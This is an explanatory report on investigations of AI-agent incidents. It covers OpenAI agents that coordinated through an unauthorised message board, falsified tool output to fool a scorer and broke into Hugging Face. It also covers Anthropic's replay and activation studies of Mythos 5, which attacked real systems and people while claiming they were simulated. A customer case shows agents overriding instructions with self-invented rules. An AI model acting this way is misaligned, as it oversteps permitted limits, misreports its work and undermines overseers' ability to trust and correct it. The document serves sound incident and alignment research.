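The Hugging Face agents' mailboxes show why the order of events isn't enough to establish that one agent copied another. On 9 July at 21:13 UTC, an agent created a directory on the message board where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created a mailbox of its own. It could have copied the idea, but in its reasoning it treated the mailbox as a new convention it might introduce, and Wijk and colleagues believe it invented the idea independently. The first clear case of copying came about eight hours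 after that, when an agent inspected a third agent's mailbox and then made one like it. A graph based only on what each agent could have seen would probably have linked all of these mailboxes.

### Joining the records of the Hugging Face attack

Most of the 1.2 million board entries that Wijk and colleagues worked with were pieces of files. The board limited the length of an entry, so agents split files into hundreds or thousands of numbered pieces. A program grouped the pieces, put them in order and tried to decode the result. For 7 to 13 July, this reduced roughly 973,000 entries to 5,161 files. The program also found about 63,000 questions, replies, ideas and results, and about 7,000 coordination messages and automated logs. It couldn't classify another 75,000 entries, most of which looked like stray pieces of files.

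The investigators then connected the messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol each transcript in sections and had it pick out the five most important messages the agent had written in that section and the ten most important it had read. A message counted as read only if the agent had done something with it. Software matched the two lists, producing links from writer to message to reader.

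This method uses judgement instead of a fixed rule to exclude false links. By the evening of 9 July, the board's main listing was 14 megabytes long, and an agent that opened it could in principle have reacted to any entry. The model kept the few entries that the agent had acted on and scored each from 1 to 5 for how much it had changed the agent's behaviour. The investigators therefore depended on Sol's judgement, which has the weaknesses described in the previous section.

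The method yielded about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, more than the board contained. When the software failed to match a message's writer and reader, it could count the message twice. It also counted messages that agents tried to post but couldn't, for example because they were too long. The links are therefore better for following an idea from one agent to another than for counting messages.

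At first the investigators weren't sure that a name on the board always referred to the same agent. Once they had the larger set of transcripts, they could trace nearly any message to its writer, and they found that a name usually did refer to the same agent, despite some cases of mistaken identity. They could then use names to help with the matching.

### Estimating when each action happened

The board's entries had timestamps, but the transcripts had only approximate start and end times for each run. The investigators could therefore put a single agent's actions in order, but could not tell whether they came before or after another agent's.

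They found the missing times by looking for clocks. An agent sometimes ran a command that printed the time, or received a web reply with the date and time in it. Between two such points, the investigators assumed that every message in the transcript (an action or a stretch of reasoning) took equally long. If the agent saw time t_a at message a and time t_b at message b, they estimated the time of message i as

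t_i = t_a + (t_b − t_a) × (i − a) / (b − a)

Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at message 100 and 14:30 at message 160. The formula puts message 120 at 14:10. But if the first command after 14:00 ran for 25 minutes, message 120 came at about 14:27.

To test the estimates, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The investigators point out that the test is too favourable, because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden one usually has close neighbours. Estimates near the start or end of a transcript, or in long stretches without a clock, may be off by hours.

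The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 tool calls. The agent had seen a clock at ten of them, and the investigators' times for those were right to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between such points, and their estimated times were right to within a few minutes. This check doesn't depend on how the known times cluster, but it covers few calls. If a quarter of all the estimates were much further off, a sample of ten would still include none of them about one time in eighteen.

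An error of a few minutes can change which agent appears to have done something first, though it hardly matters for working out which day the attack began. At least three agents seem to have falsified tool output shortly before the agent whose method then spread on the board. Perhaps their methods didn't spread because they hadn't published their code in a form that others could easily use, but the investigators think the estimated times could also be wrong. Another falsification appeared to have happened before the board existed, but the investigators now think that timing is a mistake.

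### The resulting timeline

All times are in UTC:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 June | An agent gains administrator rights on OpenAI's package server, where agents are already leaving one another messages |
| 4–6 July | The agents' heavy use brings the server down, and OpenAI replaces it with an empty one |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking exercises, and the first transcripts begin at about 21:00 |
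| 8 July | By 17:00 agents are exchanging messages on the new server; at about 23:00 PHASEONE10841 founds the main message board |
| 9 July | PHASEONE[big] takes over its projects for deceiving the scorer and assigns work to other agents |
| 10 July | At about 09:40, 38148c finds working Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July | At about 04:40, 38148c gets a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data; at about 16:00, JAN183411 runs its own code on one |
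| 12 July | At about 01:30, a large share of the agents stop at once |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off those that remain |

The joined records also help explain why the attack grew suddenly on 11 July. Only about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part until another agent reproduced 38148c's discovery and posted instructions. Participation then rose to over 90%. 38148c's transcript alone would show who had found the weakness but not how hundreds of other agents came to use it.

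The largest gap in the account is the cause of the mass stop on 12 July. The stop affected two batches of agents that had started at different times, and all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because the agents hadn't discussed running out of budget together, but they didn't check the ends of the transcripts to confirm this. OpenAI's records of which jobs stopped and why would probably settle the question.

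The answer matters for judging Hugging Face's defences. The agents' activity had already fallen considerably when Hugging Face locked them out, so the attack may have weakened mainly because of something that happened at OpenAI. The stop also means nobody knows whether the coordinators would have succeeded.

The investigators also couldn't determine why some agents believed that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the exercise's target programs. PHASEONE[big] hoped for such a connection and seemed to lose interest when others found none, but its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget. On 13 July agents regained administrator rights on OpenAI's package server, and the investigators don't know what, if anything, the agents did with them.

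### Comparing three accounts of the attack

Hugging Face built its timeline as the victim of the attack, and OpenAI's technical report describes the same events from inside the company that ran the agents. According to the passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, dated from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. It took them from logs the agents had left on a rented machine and compared them with its own platform's records. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, and Hugging Face used openly available AI models to decipher most of it.

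| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Mostly 7–13 July | 8 May to late July | 9–13 July |
| Scale of the attack | About 700 agents | Code run on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets | About 17,600 recovered actions |
| Best view of | Messages and reasoning | Earlier incidents and its own response | What reached its servers |
| Poor view of | Hugging Face's servers, and events outside those seven days | Activity on Hugging Face's servers that the agents never saw | The message board inside OpenAI |

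The accounts aren't fully independent. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the intrusion from the two companies' timelines, and OpenAI's report drew partly on their investigation. If all three describe a technical step the same way, they may be repeating one company's finding.

Times and volumes are a better test, because Hugging Face had its own platform's records while Wijk and colleagues worked from OpenAI's transcripts. Hugging Face says the attackers spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. The last recovered action came 57.5 hours, or 2.4 days, after 38148c's success at 04:40 on 11 July. The busiest day also matches. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the recovered actions fell on 11 July, the day messages on the board peaked.

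The figures for 12 July are harder to reconcile. Hugging Face recovered 3,892 actions from that day, although most of the leading agents had stopped by 01:30. Either the remaining agents were still very active or many of the actions came before then. Hourly counts from Hugging Face would show which, and help establish how much the mass stop weakened the attack.

The accounts disagree about how many credentials 38148c found on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues write that it found two working ones, while OpenAI's report gives 14 and places them in a public Hugging Face dataset. The agent wrote at the time that all of the credentials were valid and belonged to several accounts, which fits OpenAI's number better, although perhaps only two of the 14 were useful.

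The accounts also describe the attacker differently. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous "AI agent system", without identifying an operator. The later timeline, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, refers to "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 agents. Many of them worked through the same rented machine and shared what they found, so from the outside they could look like one persistent intruder. A defender who believes there is only one agent may expect the attack to end when they block one route or one agent stops.

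The accounts also differ on the agents' aims. Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's timeline, says they were looking for answers to their test in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, conclude that most were more interested in how the scorer worked. It would be hard to distinguish these aims using the victim's logs, because either could lead an agent to download the same private dataset.

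OpenAI's report goes back furthest, to 8 May, when an agent that needed files from the internet tried to get them through the package server. It failed, but accidentally left a file on the server. Four days later another agent deliberately left a note there asking for a missing file, and over time agents came to use the server as a message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a hacking exercise whose agents were exchanging messages through the server. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the exercise.

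Wijk and colleagues saw almost none of this earlier activity. They had one transcript from before the server was replaced on 6 July, and no messages from the old board for the ten days before that. OpenAI told them that the new server had started without the old messages, but wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old server's storage. Another investigator might therefore still trace events further back.

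Even with those messages, a provenance graph might not connect the old board with the new one, because no file or message needs to have passed between them. OpenAI's report mentions that the research model had been in training while earlier agents were using the unauthorised board and internet access, but does not say that the model learned the habit there. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose. If the model did learn it in training, the model itself is the link between the two boards, and tracing that link would require the training records as well as the logs of the attack.

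OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered by accident that they were investigating the same incident. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, OpenAI asked whether it was among those affected. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help revoking Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating its own break-in, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. Both companies had a record of the same credentials, which was enough to connect their investigations.

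## Working out why an agent acted

Suppose supplier-agent gives supplier 5120 a new bank account without the phone call that the wholesaler's policy requires. The change log will contain the same entry whatever the reason. The agent may have confused two suppliers with similar names. If so, the company should make it compare tax numbers before it changes a record. It may have taken "update the record from the email" as permission to skip the call, in which case somebody should rewrite the instruction. Or the transcript may show that it noted the rule and went ahead without the call. A clearer instruction probably wouldn't help in that case, so the company should withdraw the agent's right to change bank accounts and look for other rules it has ignored.

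*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of inquiry model forensics and describes it as neutral, since it can clear a model that caused harm by mistake. It adds that when researchers have investigated alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. In the case of the Claude break-ins, however, Anthropic started with a benign explanation and then found evidence against it.

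To find out why Brandt had changed a bank account, Sommer asked him and then checked his answer with Ruiz. Brandt remembered the phone call, but a model questioned about a run has only the transcript to go on, so its answer may be little more than a plausible guess. Unlike Sommer, though, someone investigating a model can return to the moment before the decision, ask the same question 300 times without the model remembering earlier attempts, or change one line of what it had read and see whether it still acts the same way.

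Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) uses four methods: reading the model's chain of thought, asking the model questions, re-running it from edited transcripts, and examining its internal activations. The company applied them mainly to the first three incidents and has studied the early Opus 4.6 run in less depth.

### Reading the chain of thought

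The researchers began with what each model had written before its actions. At action 81 of about 1,880, Mythos 5 encountered bot protection on the registration page of PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation, and it never seriously reconsidered. When security scanners installed its malicious package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

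Anthropic tested how ambiguous the evidence had been by showing each tool output on its own to separate instances of Mythos 5. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real, had described 72% as part of the simulation, and had not addressed the question for the other 27%. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

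The comparison isn't quite fair to the model, because the separate instances were answering a direct question and hadn't read the prompt, which wrongly stated that there was no internet access. That statement gave the model good reason to think that a realistic internet was simulated. But the reason should weaken as contrary evidence accumulates, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its internet was real. The internal research model did, using roughly 50,000 tokens, and still concluded that it had reached a replica of the entire internet. Its bias looks milder, since it labelled 31% of the evidence from that period as real, against 66% for a separate instance.

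The bigger weakness of this method is that the reasoning may not be faithful: it may leave out or misstate what led to the action. Anthropic concedes that the reasoning can leave things out, citing its own tests of Mythos 5 and a 2026 paper by Betley and colleagues.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the test in which an agent, Mythos 5, had invented online identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. When they replicated the test in simulation, the model frequently wrote that its human targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. If the model attacks in both cases, its claim that the targets are simulated can't fully explain the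 attacks. The researchers found similar results in other models, including some from other developers.

Even so, Anthropic puts the most trust in the chain of thought and in answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. A reviewer can give some passages more weight than others. The remark at action 81 is better evidence than the many passages about a simulation, because it doesn't help justify what the model went on to do.

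### Stopping the run and asking questions

For the second method, the researchers cut off a transcript at a chosen point, inserted a question as if a person had interrupted the run, and collected the model's answers. They did this at many points in the Mythos 5 transcript, asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems.

Around action 70, shortly after the model committed to uploading the malicious package, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It should have risen, because the evidence that the systems were real had grown in the meantime.

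Some changes in the rate of acknowledgements were unrelated to new evidence. When a transcript becomes too long for a model, software replaces the older part with a summary. Acknowledgements fell to almost zero after the first replacement and rose back to about 40% after the second. The model's statements about its situation therefore probably depended on what the summary happened to contain.

The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't see. Anthropic thinks this suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people, though it says the effect is not large.

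In some answers, the model put the chance of real harm at, say, 10%, and the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it dropped that estimate and asserted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it lowered its estimate from 5% to between 1% and 2% and called the earlier figure a lazy hedge, although nothing had changed except that someone had challenged it.

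An investigator who asked only one of these questions could have reached almost any conclusion. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often drew a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?" Asking several versions of a question at several points at least shows how unstable the answers are. Sommer couldn't have done this with Brandt, who would have realized by the second version what she was trying to find out.

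Answers about hypothetical behaviour are even weaker evidence. Researchers asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

### Changing the evidence and running the model again

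Resampling relies less on a model's self-reports. Researchers edit the transcript, let the model continue from that point many times, and have another language model classify the resulting actions. If the edit removes the reason for an action, that action should become less frequent.

Mythos 5's stated reason was that the internet was simulated. Anthropic therefore added signs of a real or a simulated system, such as real or fake certificate information, just before the model committed itself to the PyPI plan at action 67. These are the approximate results over the next five turns:

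| Added signs | Model writes that the target may be real | Model acts outside its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 45% |
| Real system | 88% | 45% |
| Simulated system | Almost never | 45% |

The signs changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on what it did. In one replay, it wrote that it was probably looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless". The pattern was the same when the replay started earlier, before the model had done anything harmful.

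The model could respond to the fact that a target was real, but only when the text said so unambiguously. When one added line described the machine as a live host on the public internet and expressly ruled out an emulation, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Its effect depended on how recently the model had read it:

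| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. It saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. For the wholesaler, this suggests that a rule at the top of supplier-agent's instructions may have little effect 300 actions later. Repeating the rule before every change of bank details would help, but it would be safer to have the accounting system enforce it.

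Replays of the AISI incident support the same conclusion. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports the main figures from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October. When researchers edited Mythos 5's notes before the attack to warn that real people could be harmed, the share of replays in which it attacked fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it was given explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. By then, the model was treating the plan as already validated in its progress notes.

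Resampling can also distinguish models that did similar damage for different reasons. Opus 4.7 openly wrote that its target was a real company, so a domain record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. The model acted against the site in about 67% of replays with the record and 69% without it. Signs that it lacked permission did deter it, as an earlier section described. Opus 4.7 seems to have misjudged what it was allowed to do, which an operator can largely fix by stating the limits, but stating the limits is not enough for Mythos 5.

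When a replay runs for several turns, a Claude model has to invent the replies that the internet would have sent, and the tested model may notice something odd about them and correctly conclude that it is in a simulation. Single-turn replays avoid this problem but show only the next step. The replayed model is also given everything in the transcript up to the point where the replay begins, including harm already done, so resampling is better for explaining why a model continued than why it started.

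### One run among many

The internal research model stopped its attack at action 1,238, when it recognised the name of a real company. In July, Anthropic noted that this model, its most recent, had stopped when it realised where it was. Anthropic thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but wanted more testing.

In testing, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that same point, so the transcript Anthropic happened to have showed one of the rarer outcomes.

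In the other 94.5%, the model might still have stopped later. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. But the chances may not be independent, because a model that has just explained away a real company's name may be more likely to do so again. It could then continue until its budget ran out. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

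In the replays, whether the model stopped depended on the company's name and on how its reasoning began. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the name with a fictitious one, and it stopped 100% of the time when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. With a neutral opening it stopped 14% of the time, which suggests that putting any words into the model's reasoning may change its behaviour somewhat. The fairest comparison for the 100% is therefore 14% rather than 5.5%.

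Another edit to the instructions allowed the model to end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. With this change, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target had gone, every time. Much of the damage in this incident may therefore have occurred because the original instructions lacked this option. No reader could have established this from the original transcript.

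The AISI test illustrates the same point without replays. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. A reviewer who opened one transcript at random would most likely have picked one of the other 34 and concluded that the model respected its limits. A reviewer who opened the worst one might have concluded that the model always invents people to pressure developers. A single transcript is enough to establish that a model did something once, but a reviewer needs many runs to learn how it tends to behave.

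### Reading internal activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic used two tools to interpret them. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a paragraph that is supposed to describe what the activation represents. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word, such as "perhaps".

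In Mythos 5's transcript, 234 actions came with text that explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description contained a signal that the environment was real, which was absent from the surrounding text. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout for the payment company Stripe, while the description mentioned a real Stripe page loading. With the template lens, signs of uncertainty appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, slightly more than the 8.2% in comparable text.

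These differences are small, and autoencoders can produce false descriptions. Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation in 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. It found a stable signal in 103 of them, or 4%. Some accusatory descriptions, such as "building a justification for continuing", may only describe the text, because the model was writing out an argument for continuing. Anthropic regards this evidence as inconclusive on its own, which seems right. It is useful mainly because it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself and points in the same direction as the other results.

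### Why Anthropic withdrew its July claim

On 30 July, Anthropic wrote that Claude compromised the three organisations while "operating under the false belief" that everything it could reach was in scope. The press repeated such statements as fact. For example, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) wrote that Mythos 5 uploaded its package "believing it was part of a simulation".

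The only evidence for this was what the models had written, which Anthropic conceded in September was not enough. By then, Anthropic knew that the same model recognised most of the evidence as real when shown it in isolation, that it admitted this twice as often in private, and that its actions barely changed when its stated belief changed.

Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It says only that the model's actions were consistent with knowing it was on the real internet. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

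The company says it was in a hurry to disclose the incidents. That was a good reason to publish early, but the victims didn't need a theory about what Claude believed. The company could have written "Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation", which was accurate in July and still is.

### Graders, developers and outside checks

Language models graded most of these results, so the comparisons between experiments are more reliable than the absolute rates. A comparison can still mislead if the added text influences the grader, which might happen if the grader also reads that the target is real. The absolute rates also vary with the set-up. In the five-turn experiment, Mythos 5 acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays from action 67. In another experiment from the same point, it proceeded on the next turn in about 77%. Because the two experiments counted different things,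 anyone quoting these figures should say what each one measures.

A more basic objection is that Anthropic was studying its own product. It has an interest in finding a fault it can fix, and it concluded that current training methods can probably address the problems. But it also published findings that embarrass it and released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyse.

The AISI study is the best answer to the objection. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that Anthropic did its analysis independently, although Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, calls the October findings a joint review. AISI rebuilt the test as a simulation while Anthropic replayed the original transcript, and both found that Mythos 5 went ahead despite signs that it would harm real people. AISI has a stake in the result,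 since it had deliberately given the model internet access and may prefer to see the fault in the model. But its interests differ from Anthropic's, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

Comparing models in the same situation also helps show how much of the behaviour came from the model. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, while three other models did so in 0% to 13% of replays from the same point. The situation alone therefore can't explain the attack. But the other models were continuing a transcript that Mythos 5 had written, and might have reached a different point if they had worked from the beginning.

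Better behaviour in newer models is hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether it comes from improved training or from models recognising that they are being evaluated. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested.

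A model's suspicion that it is being tested could bias a replay in either direction. If the model behaves well because of that suspicion, it will look safer than it is. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 instead took severely harmful actions only when it described the infrastructure, or the people it met there, as fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, any bad behaviour in a test could be excused if the model said it was being tested.

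METR doesn't appear to have published any findings on the Claude incidents by late November 2026. Its investigation had an initial term of eight weeks, which the parties could extend. Two other METR publications are easy to mistake for the investigation's findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's August report. METR's report of 5 November is about how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

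### Tracing the behaviour to its training

Explaining an agent's actions in one run does not explain why the model reasons that way. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training. Mild forms of it appeared in 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently. The most common form, found in 42% of the flagged episodes, was breaking a rule because the tests wouldn't check it. Only 0.5% of the flagged episodes involved the excuse that nothing was real.

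A comparison of two versions of the model gave a clearer result. Both started from the same checkpoint midway through training, and one then received more of the exercises that reward a model for respecting limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the version with more exercises averaged 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Each average comes from 60 simulated runs.

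This supports Anthropic's view that leaving out such exercises was a mistake. But the company had also started to penalise Mythos 5 for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. If the other version wasn't trained with that penalty, the penalty could explain part of the difference. A model that has learned to avoid unnecessary questions may also be less likely to ask whether a target is in scope.

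### A customer's suspicion of sabotage

Companies that only use an agent will face the same question with fewer tools. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes how Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper, told Google's Gemini 4 Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the company's code. Neon reported that Claude had silently added rules to ignore members' skin-tone preferences and had "intentionally sabotaged" another part of the software.

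The word "intentionally" is weak evidence because the question already included both the offence and the suspect. Kozloski then published work logs, which are more useful even though Neon had summarised them. According to Kozloski, Keeper's machine-learning lead had said to keep every preference unless it hurt accuracy. One of Claude's helper agents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside, and another added skin tone. A review agent wrote that a human should decide, but the agent repairing the code deleted the preferences anyway.

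If the logs are accurate, the agents overrode a clear instruction, but they may not have meant to harm Keeper. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) reports a different explanation, which Anthropic's spokesman Edwin Arbus gave for complaints about unfinished tasks. He said that during long jobs, Claude sometimes makes up rules and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it is allowed to do. He wasn't describing Keeper's case specifically, but a rule that one agent invented and others copied would fit the logs. It could also explain why the code threw out preferences about freckles, which have little to do with ideology.

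Keeper could test these explanations without access to Claude's activations. It could restore the code from before the change and run the same task 50 times with skin tone and 50 times with hair colour, then repeat both sets with the lead's instruction placed directly before the decision. If only skin tone disappears, even with the reminder, a rule about protected traits is the likely cause. For the audit, Keeper could ask Neon to list every departure from the written instructions, with a quotation for each. It could also include some code that Claude never touched to see whether Neon finds sabotage there too.

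A customer can't rule out every cause this way. For two days in June, Anthropic limited some of Fable 5's answers about building advanced language models without warning users. Arbus has called this a mistake, and the company estimates that it affected about 0.03% of traffic. Reruns might have shown a customer that the answers had become worse, but only Anthropic could have explained why.

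## Who investigates and what they may see

The records that would explain an agent's behaviour usually belong to the company that runs it, so outsiders can read them only if the company agrees or the law requires it. Someone also has to decide which weeks, logs and questions the investigation will cover. If the wholesaler's administrators could choose which week of session logs Harms read, they could give him a quiet week in March, and he might never learn of Voss's eleven minutes in October.

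### The terms at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt would spend two days in its offices and answer seven questions about the attack on Hugging Face:

1. Which models took part, and what did OpenAI use them for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
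6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the hacking exercise itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, and the answer suggests that the exercise was partly to blame. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into in the permitted way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.

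According to Wijk and colleagues, the agreement left out three of METR's questions: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things under other conditions, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It says a model first gained administrator rights on the package server on the first date, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. Those limits are sensible for an account of the attack, but they exclude the message boards of May and most of the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems. In a New York Times report that The Indian Express republished, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, says the break-in at OpenAI probably matters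 more for judging the incident's severity. Shlegeris is unlikely to be a hostile critic, since Greenblatt works for him.

The investigators could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, and they had to request data instead of searching the company's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said it had locked out even its own researchers. This ruled out replays like those that led Anthropic to withdraw its first account of Mythos 5. The investigators could report that agents wrote about wanting to understand the scorer, but they couldn't remove that motive from a transcript and rerun the model to see whether it still attacked.

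OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers cannot verify this.

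### How more data changed the report

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. During the first visit OpenAI added about 200 transcripts, and late on the last day it handed over the full set of 1.2 million entries. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public might have received something close to that draft.

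On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for much broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying the full data would take much longer to assemble, and invited them back for two days. During that visit they decoded many of the files on the board, but remained very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. OpenAI then confirmed their finding that the transcripts covered less than a third of the relevant activity, and invited them a third time.

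The investigators received the nearly complete set of transcripts on that third visit, on 15 and 16 August. They then discovered the falsified tool calls, which an earlier search for deception had missed. Cotra told The New York Times that they learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves. All the graphs and most of the analysis in the published report are based on the larger set.

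With more time, the investigators would probably have changed the report again. They ran twelve automated searches over the full set of transcripts but lacked the time to make much use of the results from three of them. Two of those three covered the agents' joint projects and team structures, the subject on which the investigators had changed their view most.

### Whether the investigation was independent

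OpenAI chose the investigators, the dates and much of the data, and could have declined to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost" (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). Wijk and colleagues concede that a milder concern affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, but they stand by their findings.

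Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that AI companies do not need special protection. She told The New York Times that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

The investigators argue that outsiders are most useful early, while a company is still working out what happened. OpenAI involved them at that stage, gave them over a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and made busy staff available. The investigators questioned nine staff members in some depth. They call this arrangement an excellent precedent. They took no payment but accepted free computing credit.

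OpenAI's conduct supports them up to a point. It confirmed a test that made its selection of data look poor, then supplied better data. The findings also embarrass OpenAI, which is a reason to trust them. But the case is a weaker precedent than the quality of the report suggests, because the most important improvements came from two extra visits that OpenAI was free to refuse. The wholesaler pays Harms, but a regulator sets his standards, and he would have to withdraw or decline to give an opinion if the wholesaler withheld the session logs. Wijk and colleagues had no such rule and could only describe what was missing.

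### What METR proposed and what Anthropic agreed to

METR published a proposal on 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, that companies log incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth. The Decoder summarises the proposal in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

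| | OpenAI's agreement | METR's proposal | Anthropic's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two days, later six | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Eight weeks, extendable if both sides agree |
| Transcripts | Sets that OpenAI selected, nearly all from 7–13 July | Complete transcripts or the environments themselves | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | Conversations with researchers | Interviews | Employees may share confidential information |

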